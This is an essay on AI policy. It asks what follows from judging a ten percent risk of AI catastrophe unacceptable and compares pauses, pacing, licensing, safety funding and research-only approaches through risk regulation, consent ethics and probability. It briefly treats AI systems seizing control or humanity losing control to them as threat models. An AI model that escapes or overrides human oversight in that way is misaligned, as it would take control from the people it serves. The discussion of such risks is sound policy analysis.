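# What policies follow from judging a ten percent risk of AI catastrophe unacceptable

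## The ten percent argument and the premises it leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed human abilities in most fields, and many of the people who build it think the result could be a catastrophe. Some of them estimate the chance, often at around ten percent. The ten percent argument is that AI carries about a one in ten chance of catastrophe, that nobody should accept such a chance, and that developers should therefore halt, or governments should license them, or somebody should spend much more on safety or on research. People who agree on the estimate, and find it equally intolerable, still support different policies. They can do so without contradicting themselves because each policy also depends on further premises that this short form of the argument leaves out.

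In this debate, "catastrophe" covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future. These are different events, since people could go on living under AI systems they can no longer overrule, but speakers shift between the two meanings. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Others speak only of extinction. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the looseness of the term "existential risk" a major problem in the discussion.

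The figures are personal probabilities, which express how confident someone is. A person who says ten percent finds the event about as believable as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can compute the figure from past cases, since there are none. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when a scientist names such a number, the public hears an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. That is a fair description of the number, but it doesn't show that people should ignore it, because decisions about unprecedented events have to rest on somebody's judgment. Whether ten percent is the right judgment is a separate question from what follows if it is.

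### Who has said ten percent

The ten percent figure dates from 2022, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question concerned humanity losing control of advanced AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Losing control is one of the ways AI could cause the first outcome, so it can't really be the more likely of the two. The wording of the questions, or who happened to answer them, must explain some of the gap, so it would be unwise to base much on the difference between 5% and 10%.

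The argument reached a larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

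Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered within hours. In his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he confirmed that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own figure above 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

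Three days after resigning, Coxon put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). Hubinger's post doesn't state that condition, so the two men may be estimating different things.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and said 1% would be silly, though he also said nobody knows how to make a sound estimate. His estimates vary with the outcome and the period. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and in October 2026 he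 gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades.

Hinton's advice to governments has varied less than his estimates of the risk. He wants worldwide regulation. In the *Newsnight* interview, which 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports in Chinese, he argued that states which agree on little else share an interest in stopping AI from replacing humanity. He expected them to cooperate eventually but was unsure whether they would do so in time. A week later he addressed a briefing for US senators at the Capitol. Fortune quotes him telling the public to press governments into serious action, because the large companies are lobbying for even less regulation than they have now.

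### The aircraft at the gate

The popular form of the argument is that nobody would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing. In a *New York Times* essay in March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone aboard. Both figures came from the AI Impacts survey. Harari, Harris and Raskin concluded that society should first gain time.

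In the October interview, Hinton said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in. He was replying to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who had dismissed his figure as unscientific. In the reply, reported in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton says he isn't predicting anything and uses the number to convey that the danger is real and serious, which the comparison does well. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, writes that we would never let a car on the road at those odds. That is a regulator's decision rather than a passenger's, and a regulator who bars a dangerous car normally lets the maker fix it and apply again. So the car comparison can suggest either refusing to go any further with AI or setting up a system of approvals.

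As an argument for a policy, the aircraft analogy relies on premises beyond the ten percent risk. A passenger who refuses to board eliminates her own risk of dying in that crash, loses only a trip, and can probably take another plane tomorrow. These premises make refusal the obvious choice, but with AI they are all in doubt. If one developer stops, its rivals may continue and expose everyone to the risk, and many worried researchers keep working on AI because they fear this. Forgoing AI may also mean losing large benefits. Coxon himself remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026).

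### The argument written out

With the assumptions of the gate made explicit, the argument has five premises. People usually state the first two.

1. AI carries about a 10% chance of catastrophe.
2. A chance of that size is unacceptable.
3. The proposed policy would lower the chance.
4. The policy's own costs and dangers are smaller than the gain from lowering it.
5. No available alternative would do better.

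The conclusion is that those with the power to adopt the policy should adopt it.

The title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a reaction to Hubinger's post, states premise 2 plainly. It is less clear what "unacceptable" commits a person to, but on any ordinary reading the first two premises give a reason to look for something better than the present course. They don't identify what that would be. Someone who goes directly from them to a pause, for example, is reasoning that "something must be done, this is something, so this must be done", a pattern made famous by the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*.

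Knowing that the chance of catastrophe is 10% doesn't establish how much a given policy would reduce it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a worldwide pause that every country keeps and researchers use well might lower the chance to 6%. A pause by only the most careful developer might let a careless one take the lead and raise the chance to 11%. Premises 1 and 2 are true in both cases, but the first pause may well be worth having and the second does harm. The 10% figure does limit the possible benefit, since no policy can lower the risk by more than ten percentage points.

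Wanting the reduction badly doesn't fill the gap in the argument either. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he would burn his equity to the ground for a 1% higher chance of getting out alive. His willingness to make that trade doesn't show that anything he could do would reduce the risk by that much. That depends on the problem's tractability, which is how much a given amount of money, effort or delay would reduce the risk. A person can be certain of premise 2 and have no idea about tractability.

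Premise 4 is there because policies have dangers as well as bills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that developers need more powerful AI to make later AI safer. If he is right, a halt delays some of the safety work along with the danger. (Pachocki nevertheless favours voluntary steps to slow down, and binding rules that might hold every company to a more considered pace, so he evidently doesn't think the point settles the matter.)

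Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the clearest use of premise 5. He backs an international plan under which each country regulates its own AI companies and every country can verify what the others are doing. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report his view that the plan amounts to Russian roulette with everyone, but that every alternative is worse. Someone who treated premise 2 as a rule for rejecting policies would have to reject this one, since it leaves a risk above ten percent. Kokotajlo's case for the plan rests entirely on comparing it with the alternatives, so it would hold even if his estimate were 5% or 30%, provided the alternatives remained worse.

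Forlini's complaint about Coxon is about the same missing steps. She wrote that his post pointed to no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no legislation, and she didn't know what to tell a friend who asked what to do. A warning can be true and useful without proposing a policy, but the policy needs separate support.

### Four policies

Four kinds of proposal usually follow the judgment.

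A pause halts the development of more capable AI, whether by one developer, one country or all of them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants a worldwide pause, and in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment he discussed whether the United States, China and the other major players could agree to one. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing four days after Coxon left, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

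Licensing requires developers to get official approval before they train, use or release an advanced model. It need not slow developers whose models pass, and how much it lowers the risk depends on what the approving body can detect.

Safety investment means money, staff and computing power for making AI systems safer. For example, Resolution, a new organisation that combines automated alignment research with theory, recently raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

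The fourth policy, research only, is to study how large the risk is and what would reduce it, without restricting development in the meantime.

Most of these policies can be combined. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, is pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets, and his interview with Reed also covers whether governments should slow AI while researchers find out which safety methods they can trust. The two fit together well because a slowdown would give researchers more time. A licensing body could also make approval depend on safety work. The exception is a research-only policy, which rules out a pause or licensing for as long as it lasts, so anyone who chooses it opposes restrictions for now.

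A project can be funded to reduce the risk, to learn about it, or both. In 2026 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow medallist Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives two reasons for supporting such work. The first is that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Funding risk reduction on that basis is very good value if the 0.1 figure is right. His second reason is that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wants as many people as possible thinking seriously about it. This is a reason to fund learning about the risk, even without confidence that anyone can lower it today. But that learning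 is worth the money only if the findings could change what somebody does and arrive in time for them to do it.

### Similar numbers, different conclusions

Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, gave roughly the same estimate of the risk, and believed that nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Coxon calls Anthropic the most responsible of the companies he knows and says he hasn't seen it compromise on safety. He expects competition to weaken its safety practices, though. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He wants developers to agree among themselves to slow down, starting with limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and perhaps to see wider international agreements afterwards. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over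 AI development pace* (2026), he welcomed Amodei's essay as a substantial step towards such a slowdown. Hubinger's post proposes no policy. If staying in his job expresses a view, it is presumably that alignment work at a leading company lowers the risk more than leaving would. That is a disagreement with Coxon about premises 3 and 5, which changing the ten percent estimate would not resolve.

Hinton, with much the same figure, puts governments first and voluntary agreement nowhere in particular.

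Elon Musk said at a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the risk was 10 or 20%, and that he thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and he founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. In September 2026 he again supported slowing down. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) links to a Channel 4 News report that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Amodei's call. These positions are consistent if Musk thinks that a joint slowdown lowers the risk and that stopping alone doesn't, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether he reasons this way.

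Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5 to 10% seriously in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for speeding up defensive technology, meaning tools that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he preferred to begin with legal liability and described a "soft pause" as a stronger measure in case liability proved too weak. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He therefore accepts that a pause could lower the risk, but disagrees with its advocates about what to try first.

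It is also possible to support AI policies without accepting the ten percent estimate. Lambert thinks the probability of extinction is so low that it isn't worth discussing, but he still worries about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and about biological risks. He wants AI companies to be more open about what their models do and to be punished when they commit crimes unintentionally.

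## What "unacceptable" commits a person to

People use premise 2, that a ten percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, to make at least three different claims. Some mean that a better option is available (the comparative reading). Others mean that the risk is above a level no activity should exceed, whatever good it does (the limit reading), or that nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it (the rights reading). Coxon's complaint about companies gambling with our lives probably contains all three. It still matters which one a person relies on, because they support different policies and allow different excuses.

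### A better option exists

The comparative reading goes back to *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book by the decision researchers Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Stephen Derby and Ralph Keeney. They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and that every option brings some mixture of risk, cost and benefit. Nobody can therefore say whether ten percent is too much without knowing the alternatives, which normally include doing nothing. The best option need not be the safest, since a slightly more dangerous one may cost much less or do much more good, and a person can choose it without being content with its risk.

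Suppose an operation kills 10% of patients, and the disease it cures kills 40% of those who go untreated. A patient who wants to live should have the operation. If surgeons then develop another operation that works equally well and kills only 2%, the old one becomes unacceptable, although its death rate hasn't changed. And a patient whose disease kills only 5% of untreated patients should have refused the old operation even before the safer one existed.

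Someone who calls the AI risk unacceptable in this sense is claiming that a better option exists, so she has already assumed premises 3 to 5, which make the case for a particular policy. She can't use the word "unacceptable" to argue for those premises. If she has no particular option in mind, she can't yet call the risk unacceptable in this sense.

The comparative reading therefore supports whichever policy is better than the alternatives, even if that policy leaves a large risk, as Kokotajlo's plan does. A developer can also use it to argue that its rivals would build the same system anyway. If that is true, and its withdrawal would change nothing, withdrawing is no better in terms of risk.

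Whether humanity resembles the patient depends on what the disease represents. Without more capable AI, no known threat gives humanity a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade. Individual people do face death from aging and illness, and some might live longer if AI speeds up medicine. But a patient with a slowly progressing disease should usually wait if the hospital expects a safer technique next year. So building AI now should be compared with building it later and more safely, as well as with never building it.

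### Above a limit

Regulators sometimes reject a risk because of its size. The best-known scheme for doing this belongs to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It grew out of Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1986. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and HSE quotes his view that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to work hazards in general, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies it to sites where major accidents could happen.

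The scheme has three regions. Risks in the lowest region are "broadly acceptable", meaning they are so small that the regulator wouldn't usually ask for further precautions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, meaning society will live with them for the sake of the benefits if those responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. Those responsible must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits.

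For deaths, HSE expresses the boundaries numerically, as a given person's chance of dying per year. Spreading the ten percent risk evenly over a decade makes it comparable. The yearly chance *p* then satisfies (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.9, so *p* is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95. If the catastrophe is human extinction, *p* is also each person's yearly chance of dying in it.

| HSE boundary | Yearly chance of death | A 1% yearly chance is higher by about |
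|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| Top of the "broadly acceptable" region | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times |

Even spread over a century instead of a decade, a ten percent risk comes to about 1 in 950 per year, ten times the limit for the public. It would have to be spread over a thousand years to meet that limit. The definition of catastrophe matters a little more than the time period, since HSE has no figure for people who live on under AI systems they can't overrule. But if only half of the ten percent is extinction, the yearly chance of death over a decade is still about fifty times the public limit.

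A yearly chance of one in a hundred is also HSE's rough figure for the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime. On the ten percent estimate, then, AI would about double the average person's yearly chance of dying. This individual figure makes the risk sound almost bearable because it leaves out that ordinary deaths happen one at a time, so the population continues.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion per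 year. Nobody could show that any technology met that limit, which is a good reason not to apply a rule made for chemical works to human extinction. HSE itself says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

Still, by the standards of ordinary safety regulation, ten percent is far too high. An activity with a risk this high has to stop unless its operators can modify it to bring the risk down, or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE's examples include both a ban and a modification. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workers' exposure to it was so hard to control. With lead glazes for pottery, manufacturers found ways to make the lead much less soluble. The law then banned only the dangerous glazes, and pottery production continued.

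So someone who applies a tolerability limit to AI still needs to know whether anyone can make it safe. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so for now superintelligence is closer to the carcinogen than to the pots. Less capable systems may be different, and a rule that treated all AI systems alike would need further justification.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive would let emergency services run intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. An AI company that stays at the frontier to keep a more reckless company from leading is asking for a similar exemption. If "unacceptable" is read as a limit, the company may ask for one, but it has to prove its case, and wanting the benefits of AI isn't enough.

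The limits themselves come with qualifications. HSE calls them guidelines and admits that they rarely bite, because most British industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first. They also work best where a hazard has an operator whom the regulator can order to fix it. The ten percent belongs to no single operator, and a regulator would have to divide any overall limit among developers or models. Another objection is that an industrial risk estimate draws on accident records and engineering, while the ten percent is a personal judgment. That is true, but HSE asks for the best available scientific advice where evidence is lacking, and doesn't treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. (The "maximum tolerable risk" that some economists calculate is a different thing. It is the largest risk worth running for a given benefit, so it belongs to the comparative reading.)

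Some AI developers haven't set their own limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert produce weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but states no maximum risk. The review recommends that the company set one, ideally as a probability and a severity.

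### Imposed without consent

The patient in the surgery example chose her operation. A surgeon who operated without asking her would have wronged her even if he improved her chances. Fischhoff, in a later article also called *Acceptable Risk*, separates regulating a technology logically, which requires looking at all its risks and benefits, from regulating it ethically. His considerations include whether people took on the risk voluntarily and whether anyone compensates them for it.

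The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has worked out this side of the question most fully, in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) and *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He objects to the usual method of risk analysis, which adds up everybody's benefits and dangers and approves the activity if the total is positive. This lets a benefit to one person offset a danger to another. Hansson starts from the presumption that each person has a right not to have others expose her to risk.

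The obvious objection to requiring consent from everyone put at risk is that it would forbid ordinary life. Driving to the shops exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death, and burning wood exposes neighbours to smoke. Nobody gets everyone's consent first, and trying would be hopeless because a single refusal could block something that everyone else wanted.

Hansson agrees that the right can't be absolute. His answer is to say when exposure is permissible without individual consent: it must be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving passes, more or less. Drivers endanger one another and everybody gets to travel. (Pedestrians who never drive have a weaker bargain, and that seems to me the sort of complaint his test ought to pick up.)

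AI development at a ten percent risk has trouble passing this test. The staff of a few companies impose the risk on eight billion people who pose no comparable danger to them, so the arrangement isn't reciprocal. A company could reply that cures and cheaper goods will reach everyone. Whether the risk works to someone's advantage then depends on who she is and what would happen to her otherwise. A woman of eighty with cancer might gain from a gamble that is terrible for a healthy child. The test therefore still requires comparing outcomes, but separately for each person, so the woman's gain can't offset the child's loss.

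The rights reading gives the strongest support for one company stopping alone, or one engineer resigning. A factory owner who poisons a river can't excuse himself by pointing out that the plant upstream poisons it too. Likewise, a developer doesn't gain the right to endanger people because rivals would build the system anyway. The duty to stop would hold even if stopping lowered nobody's risk. Some readers will see integrity in that, and others a flaw in the reasoning.

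The guidance for governments is less direct. A worldwide pause might also cause deaths without the consent of those who die, if AI would otherwise have produced treatments in time. But most people who take rights seriously think it worse to impose a danger, as AI development would, than to withhold a rescue, as a pause would. Governments can also give a kind of collective consent through elections and public approvals, which is an argument for licensing that doesn't depend only on how much risk a licence removes. However, an American licence wouldn't amount to consent from Kenyans, who would bear the same risk.

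### What the public says it would accept

Surveys are the closest thing to evidence of where the public would set a limit. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), the psychologist Michael Noetel reports on a survey of 933 Australians, whose technical report dates to November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Eighty percent supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half the respondents wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer.

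The delay question is comparative, and it assumes a disputed premise, that waiting ten years would cut the risk tenfold. Most Australians would apparently accept the delay on that premise, but their answer is not evidence that the premise is true. The question about a 1% risk comes closer to measuring a limit on acceptable risk, and the public is evenly split on it, even with very large benefits on offer. It seems unlikely that many more people would accept a ten percent risk, though the split suggests it is too simple to say that everyone would refuse.

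Noetel also reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and calculates that expert estimates of AI risk are at least 4,000 times worse. He compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At roughly 300 people per aircraft, that would kill about 550,000 people a year, compared with about 150 on commercial flights. The ratio therefore appears to compare average deaths per year. Respondents who want AI to be as safe as flying may have been thinking of something more familiar, such as a system that doesn't fail in a hospital, so I wouldn't treat their answer as support for a particular limit on the probability of extinction.

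An American poll gives another reason for caution, which is that people can call a risk intolerable in a survey without its changing how they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It asked about beliefs and priorities, rather than how much risk people would accept. Some 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so only about 2% thought it likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among all voters.

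### The Compton limit

At least in the popular version of the story, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American programme to build an atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project, set a numerical limit on the risk of ending the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's Los Alamos laboratory, had travelled to Michigan to warn him of a possibility that the physicist Edward Teller had raised. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that made more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of this was below three in a million. The ten percent estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times that limit.

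The evidence for the number is poor. It comes from a 1959 Sunday supplement article by Buck, which also brought the scenario to public attention, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and denied that there was ever a threshold. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, so it isn't clear how much she interviewed him. The memoir gives no number, but it does say that nobody should ever make the bombs unless the calculations showed firmly that they couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

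Even the figure varies between accounts. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller than in other accounts. He also presents it as the result of a calculation, while others describe it as a limit Compton chose.

Bethe may have been too dismissive. He said that ignition was impossible, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down the concerns of 1945. Nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the test, so Physics Today concludes that physicists couldn't yet rule ignition out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up their analysis the following year and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. At the most dangerous temperature the margin was only a factor of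 about 1.6, but that temperature was far beyond anything a bomb could reach. Most likely, the physicists took the danger seriously, did the calculations and thought it negligible by the time of the test. It is unclear whether Compton ever put a number on the risk he would accept.

The case is still useful as a thought experiment. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and no other country was close to testing a bomb. If the risk had been ten percent, the Americans could have removed it, at least for some years, by calling off the test. They would have had a better option, no way to make the bomb safe, and no permission from the rest of the world. All three readings of "unacceptable" therefore support stopping, and "don't do it" follows almost directly from the judgment. With AI it follows much less directly, because no single developer can remove the whole risk by stopping. All the developers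 together could, which is why advocates of a worldwide pause work so hard to get everyone to join.

In his best-known remark about the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, Compton compared it with defeat by the Nazis. He said it would be better to accept slavery under them than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He and Oppenheimer nevertheless kept the project going while their colleagues worked on the calculation, because they feared a German bomb. Continuing while committed to stopping if the answer is bad can be a sensible policy, but only if somebody can find the answer in time. The physicists had a question they could answer by calculation, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

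### Precautions that rule themselves out

The precautionary principle may not resolve these difficulties. Its supporters want people to act on serious threats before anyone can prove them. In its strong versions, people should refrain from an activity that might cause grave harm until someone shows that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids every option, including regulation and doing nothing. Banning the pesticide DDT, for example, protects wildlife but may let malaria spread in some countries, so a regulator who applied the rule consistently could neither permit DDT nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

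Someone could easily make the same objection about AI. Continued development might end in catastrophe, but a pause might leave people without a defence against a future pandemic.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the trouble comes from leaving the principle vague. A usable version specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should do about it. One such version is to restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that the version used to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the less costly.

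This largely answers Sunstein's objection. If any conceivable harm counts against an option, every option fails, but some pass if the bar is higher. Unchecked greenhouse gas emissions could plausibly cause a catastrophe, whereas a modest carbon tax has no plausible way of causing one, even if it turns out to be expensive. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, so his view is closer to this one than the dispute suggests.

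Applied to AI, the consistency test counts most heavily against a halt by the most careful developer alone, because rivals might overtake it. Anyone who counts a reckless race as a reason to restrict AI must also count it against a lone halt. A worldwide halt that every country can verify does better, although secret projects could still undermine it. Safety investment passes the test unless the work also makes AI more capable, which could add to the danger it is meant to reduce.

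A research-only policy differs from the others because it lets the dangerous activity continue. Steel holds that scientific uncertainty alone shouldn't be a reason for inaction, so supporters of this policy need a better argument than that the risk is uncertain. They might say that the evidence for catastrophe is too weak to justify action, but that is hard to reconcile with a ten percent estimate.

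Steel's preference for cheaper precautions would favour safety investment over a worldwide halt if both would deal with the threat. But if safety investment reduced the risk by half a percentage point and a halt reduced it by five, the lower cost would be a poor reason to choose safety investment.

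## What the ten percent is conditional on

Coxon's 10%, Hubinger's slightly higher figure and Kokotajlo's 15% are similar, but they are estimates of different things. Someone who says AI carries a ten percent chance of catastrophe could mean any of them.

Coxon's figure assumes that AI companies don't get things in check, so it is close to a current-terms risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues under today's rules, incentives and pace. Hubinger's figure has no condition and reads most naturally as an all-in forecast, which averages over everything that may happen, including new laws, treaties and changes of heart. Kokotajlo's figure is the risk given the international plan he supports. A policy's effect is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, so nobody can calculate that effect from an all-in forecast alone.

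### One forecast, very different prospects

In an invented example, a strong response to the danger is as likely as not, and the risk of catastrophe is 16% without the response and 4% with it. The overall forecast is the average of the two, 10%, and the response lowers the risk by 12 percentage points. If the risk were instead 10% with or without the response, the forecast would still be 10%, but the response would not lower the risk.

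The arithmetic is the law of total probability. If *C* is catastrophe, *R* is a strong response, and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*C* | not *R*) × P(not *R*)

The first set of numbers gives 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.10. The last row of the table shows a more extreme case, also invented.

| Chance of a response | Risk without it | Risk with it | All-in forecast | Response is worth |
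|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 4% | 10% | 12 points |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1% | 10% | 90 points |

The risk without a response exceeds the all-in forecast by the chance of a response times its benefit. In the first row, the risk without a response is 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 percent. The two figures are therefore close only if a response is unlikely or wouldn't help much.

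If the 10% is a current-terms risk, no policy can lower it by more than ten points. That limit doesn't hold for an all-in forecast, as the 12 and the 90 show. But somebody campaigning for the response in the first row shouldn't claim the full 12 points. The response already had an even chance of happening, so making it certain lowers the forecast by six points, from 10% to 4%. Raising its chance from 50% to 60% lowers the forecast by 1.2 points.

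### Which number people have been giving

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known ten percent estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten, and the chance from all causes together at one in six. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes losing control of the future to AI even if people survive.

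Ord's estimates already assume that people will respond to the risks. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that his best guess for the overall risk was about one in three under business as usual, and that he lowered it to one in six because he expected people to act. He thought they could remove practically all the danger if they really tried. His book makes the same allowance in all its estimates, including the ten percent for AI. Ord gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI, but it would be about 20% if he expected the response to halve every risk.

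He suggested that one in three might be the better headline, since it is roughly the difference in risk between carrying on as now and making a full effort. He is surely right for the purpose of choosing policies. He kept the all-in figure because that is what a probability normally means, and because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that concern and spending stay at their present level, or that they keep growing at their present rate.

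The risk on current terms also changes over time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. In 2020 these would have counted as part of the response Ord hoped for. They are now part of the current terms, so an estimate of the risk on current terms should include its date.

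Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. That margin is wider than the gap between his two totals, but the distinction between them still matters because a mistake about how hard AI is to control would probably move both in the same direction. The same post notes that it isn't clear whether the one in ten includes deliberate misuse or a gradual handover of power to machines. Ord mentions both, but he mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control.

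It is harder to tell which number people gave in the surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions in 2023. The main question was how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another was how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the main question, and the median was 5%.

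None of these questions specified what respondents should assume about laws, treaties or safety work. Taken literally, they call for a forecast that accounts for whatever precautions respondents expect. But Ord thinks people often assume such estimates describe business as usual. If some respondents did, the medians mix two kinds of answer. Treating the surveyed 5% or 10% as the risk if no one acts to reduce it would therefore be a mistake.

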